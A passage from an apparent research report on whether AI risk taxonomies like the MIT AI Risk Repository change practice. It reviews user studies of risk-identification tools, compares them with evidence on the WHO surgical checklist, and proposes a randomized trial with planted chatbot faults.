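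| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Farsight* | 42 Google employees | Two versions of the tool against a written guide with 20 categories of harm | Participants later named 2.4 or 3.0 more harms unaided after the tool, and 0.14 fewer after the guide | More risks named |
| *RiskRAG* | 38 developers, 40 designers, 37 media professionals | New report against the risk section of the original model card | Developers named more risks and countermeasures; developers and designers gave better reasons | More risks named, better reasons, and an imaginary choice |
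| *Privy* | 24 practitioners who were not privacy experts | Help from a language model against a worksheet, both with the same taxonomy | Experts rated the relevance of the risks 5.09 against 4.06 out of 6 | Better risks named |
| Tang and colleagues | 21 graduate students and researchers | Before and after, with no control group | Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures | Opinions of their own plans |

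None of the four measured a change in a real product.

#### The guide with 20 categories

The written guide in the Farsight study is the closest thing to a published test of a general harm taxonomy. The guide combined the taxonomy with questions from Microsoft about who might use a product and how it could hurt them. Participants first spent up to ten minutes on their own listing harms from an AI feature that summarizes emails. They then used either the guide or one version of the Farsight tool to examine a detector of toxic text. Finally, they worked on their own again, on a feature that summarizes articles.

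The 14 people who had used the guide named no more harms at the end than at the start. That is a poor result for a taxonomy, but 14 people are too few for a firm conclusion, and three of them account for much of the decline. The researchers suspect that the guide tired participants out. Participants also described its taxonomy as a "mental checklist", and some began to consider under-represented groups. The guide may therefore have changed which harms people thought of without increasing the number.

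A longer list of harms is not necessarily better. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged how likely and how severe each harm was, and found no significant change after any of the three aids. But the raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

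#### Better answers, and who wrote them

*Privy* has better evidence on quality. Thirteen privacy experts rated the reports without knowing which version of the tool each participant had used. They found the risks in the language-model group's reports more relevant, and they rated that group's plans higher for fit to the product (4.96 against 3.46 out of 6) and practicality (4.42 against 3.42).

Some participants copied the language model's suggestions unchanged, so the experts were partly grading the model. Because both groups used the same taxonomy, the experiment can't show whether having one helped. It does suggest that people get more from a taxonomy when a tool applies the categories to their own product, which readers of the MIT Repository have to do themselves.

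Participants barely noticed the difference between the two versions, giving them almost identical usability scores (76.0 and 75.6 out of 100) and rating neither as significantly more useful. People can evidently be poor judges of how much a tool has improved their work. This is a problem for the RiskLens study, because its evidence on risk plans consists of self-ratings. Anyone who has just spent an hour improving a plan will probably rate the new version higher. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of their recommendations from that of the session's other activities.

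#### A choice between two models

The *RiskRAG* experiment came closest to measuring a decision. Participants chose between two AI models for a task such as describing a news organization's photographs. They then read a risk report on the models and an account of a past failure, in which a system had labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", and could change their choice. Each participant did this once with a RiskRAG report and once with ordinary model cards.

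Of the 38 developers, 82% changed their choice after the new report and 76% after the ordinary cards, a difference of two people. Of the 40 designers, 70% and 62% did, a difference of three. The researchers had chosen models of similar quality, so a changed choice was not necessarily a better one. Participants also read about a failure in both conditions, which may explain much of the switching.

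Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell more after the new report, which the researchers link to more careful thinking, and some participants did write more cautiously. But the difference in confidence was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

#### From noticing a risk to acting on it

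Participants in the Privy study doubted that noticing more risks would change much at work. One said leadership would decide whether to fix a privacy problem or release the feature anyway. Another expected a boss to reply that privacy was not the first priority. A third thought developers would keep privacy reports from their managers to avoid admitting they had missed something.

In the Farsight study, one participant said that seeing more harms would make them reconsider whether to continue with a feature. Others felt anxious or overwhelmed, because the tool showed them problems and offered no way to solve them.

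In an older experiment, from 2018, McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. They told some participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and gave the others no such instruction. The two groups made much the same decisions. A code of ethics is vaguer than a list of risks, and the dilemmas were hypothetical, but the result suggests that reading a document may not be enough to make people act on it.

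### What happened with the surgical checklist

Medicine has far better evidence on whether a list can change practice. Surgical staff go through the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm who the patient is and which part of the body they are operating on, and later count the sponges and needles.

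Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India and the United States. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, and compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
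| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Deaths almost halved in the first study and barely changed in the second. Ontario's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a useful benefit, but not one as large as in the eight hospitals.

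Neither study had a control group over the same period, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected both results. Ontario's patients also started at lower risk, which left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for new habits to form.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. In the eight-hospital study, local teams led the work, trained staff, and learned from the researchers where their hospital's existing practice fell short. The share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. In Ontario, the provincial government made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist, which gave them a reason to report high figures whatever staff did in the operating room.

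Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that staff had probably not really used the checklist in many operations. The study's researchers had not watched any operations, so they couldn't check. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations on children at an American hospital. The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time, but on average they carried out 4 of its 13 items, and never all 13.

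A randomized trial suggests the checklist can work when staff do use it. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so specialties still waiting for it served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the drop in deaths could have been due to chance.

#### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

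The surgical checklist is short, and the team goes through each item while someone in the room can still act on it. A surgeon who hears that the patient hasn't had antibiotics knows what to do next. The MIT Repository has 1,725 entries, grouped into 24 subdomains, and doesn't specify when anyone should consult it or who should respond to its entries.

A surgical checklist reminds surgeons to do things they already know they should do, such as counting the sponges, while the Repository is meant to suggest risks that people have never considered. Success in surgery is therefore weak evidence that a repository would work. The failures of surgical checklists are more relevant, because a vague heading is even easier to tick off without acting on it than a concrete item.

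Someone could, however, use the Repository to write a proper checklist. The hospital with the medicines chatbot might turn "unequal performance across groups" into one item: at the meeting that approves the launch, a pharmacist confirms that staff have tested dose questions in the five languages patients use most. This adds a person, a time and an action to the Repository's entry. The hospital would have to write such an item for every subdomain it considers relevant.

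### How a list could make things worse

#### Anchoring on what is listed

A list can narrow people's attention to what is on it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version with several major causes removed. Going by the first group's answers, they should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

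A longer list omits fewer risks, but it may also look complete, which gives readers less reason to search for others. Some participants in the Privy study worried about this. One deliberately wrote down their own ideas before looking at the tool's suggestions, and another warned that less experienced colleagues might accept whatever it suggested.

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), 45 AI practitioners came up with 244 distinct risks of companion chatbots without seeing any list. They did this in eight workshops, each lasting under two hours. The researchers also had several AI systems generate risks for the same kind of product, and these matched only 108 of the 244 (44%). If the practitioners had considered only the AI-generated risks, they would have missed more than half of the risks they came up with themselves.

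That doesn't prove they would have stopped there. The same project later compared young chatbot users who started from the AI-generated risks with others who started from the practitioners' risks. Such a comparison can show which starting list works better, but not whether either works better than starting without a list.

None of the four tool studies found anchoring. The Farsight results even suggest the opposite, since people who had seen the tool's suggestions later named more harms for a different product. But a higher total can hide anchoring, because someone might name four more harms of the kinds they had just seen and one fewer of any other kind. To detect anchoring, researchers would have to count listed and unlisted risks separately.

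#### Filing in place of judgement

A list can also make people feel they have dealt with a risk once they have categorized it. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), 26 workers each used three taxonomies to classify five risks of using AI agents at work. They found a category for at least 96% of the risks with each taxonomy, but with MIT's Domain Taxonomy, 52% of their answers went into one domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

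One participant, a family doctor, looked at a case in which a patient might get the wrong medication. She felt that MIT's taxonomy emphasized the technical failure over the danger to the patient. A hospital that filed the case this way would have a risk register that looked complete but contained little about overdoses.

The study has limits as evidence against MIT's taxonomy. La Malfa and colleagues compared it with their own taxonomy, which they had designed for exactly this kind of risk. Many of the risks involved an AI agent making a mistake, so a large share would reasonably fall under system failures, a heading that MIT's subdomains divide further. The researchers measured how easily people could classify risks, not whether a vague heading led to worse decisions.

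The best evidence of box-ticking still comes from surgery. None of the AI studies followed a team long enough to see whether completing a list made the team less careful.

### A trial of a merged list

To test a meta-review directly, researchers would need a product whose faults they already know and teams to change it. They could give every team the same medicines chatbot with ten planted faults. Six would fit plainly under MIT's subdomains, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms in Spanish answers or revealing an earlier patient's phone number. The other four would be problems that the subdomain names don't bring to mind, such as extra work for nurses who have to correct the chatbot's notes.

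Each team would include a developer, a clinician and a manager. It would have two days and a fixed budget to test the chatbot, change it, and decide whether to release it. The researchers would assign teams at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What the team receives |
|---|---|
| A | No list, but the same amount of time to discuss risks |
| B | One existing framework, such as NIST's profile of generative AI risks |
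| C | MIT's 24 subdomains with their descriptions |
| D | A one-page checklist based on the subdomains, to complete before the release decision |

Comparing C with A would show whether the merged list does better than thinking without one, and comparing C with B, whether merging adds anything to a single good framework. Comparing D with C would test whether the form of the list matters more than its contents. Half of the teams in group C would write down their own risks before seeing the subdomains, so that anchoring could be measured. If the other half found fewer of the four unlisted faults, the list had probably narrowed their search.

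The main outcome would be the number of planted faults left in the chatbot each team releases, counted by testers who don't know which group the team was in. A team could get a perfect score by cancelling the project or making the chatbot refuse every question, so the testers would also have to count how many ordinary questions it answers correctly. Recording which faults each team named would show how often teams notice a fault but don't fix it.

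The trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies. Suppose the number of faults that teams fix has a standard deviation of 2, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one fault between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. The number of teams in each group would be

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² ≈ 63

The trial would need 252 teams for all four groups, or 63 per group, which comes to about 1,500 working days for teams of three. In the Farsight study, 14 people used each aid first. With 14 teams per group, this trial could reliably detect only differences of about two faults or more. If the full trial is too expensive, a funder could start with groups A and C, which would need 126 teams.

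Testing with planted faults wouldn't show whether patients benefit. To test that, researchers could randomize when hospitals planning to launch chatbots receive the list, as was done with the Norwegian surgical specialties and their checklist. Pharmacists who didn't know which hospitals already had the list would check samples of the chatbots' answers for wrong doses. The trial would need many hospitals. A faulty chatbot repeats its mistakes, so even ten thousand answers from one hospital would be little evidence of the list's effect at others.
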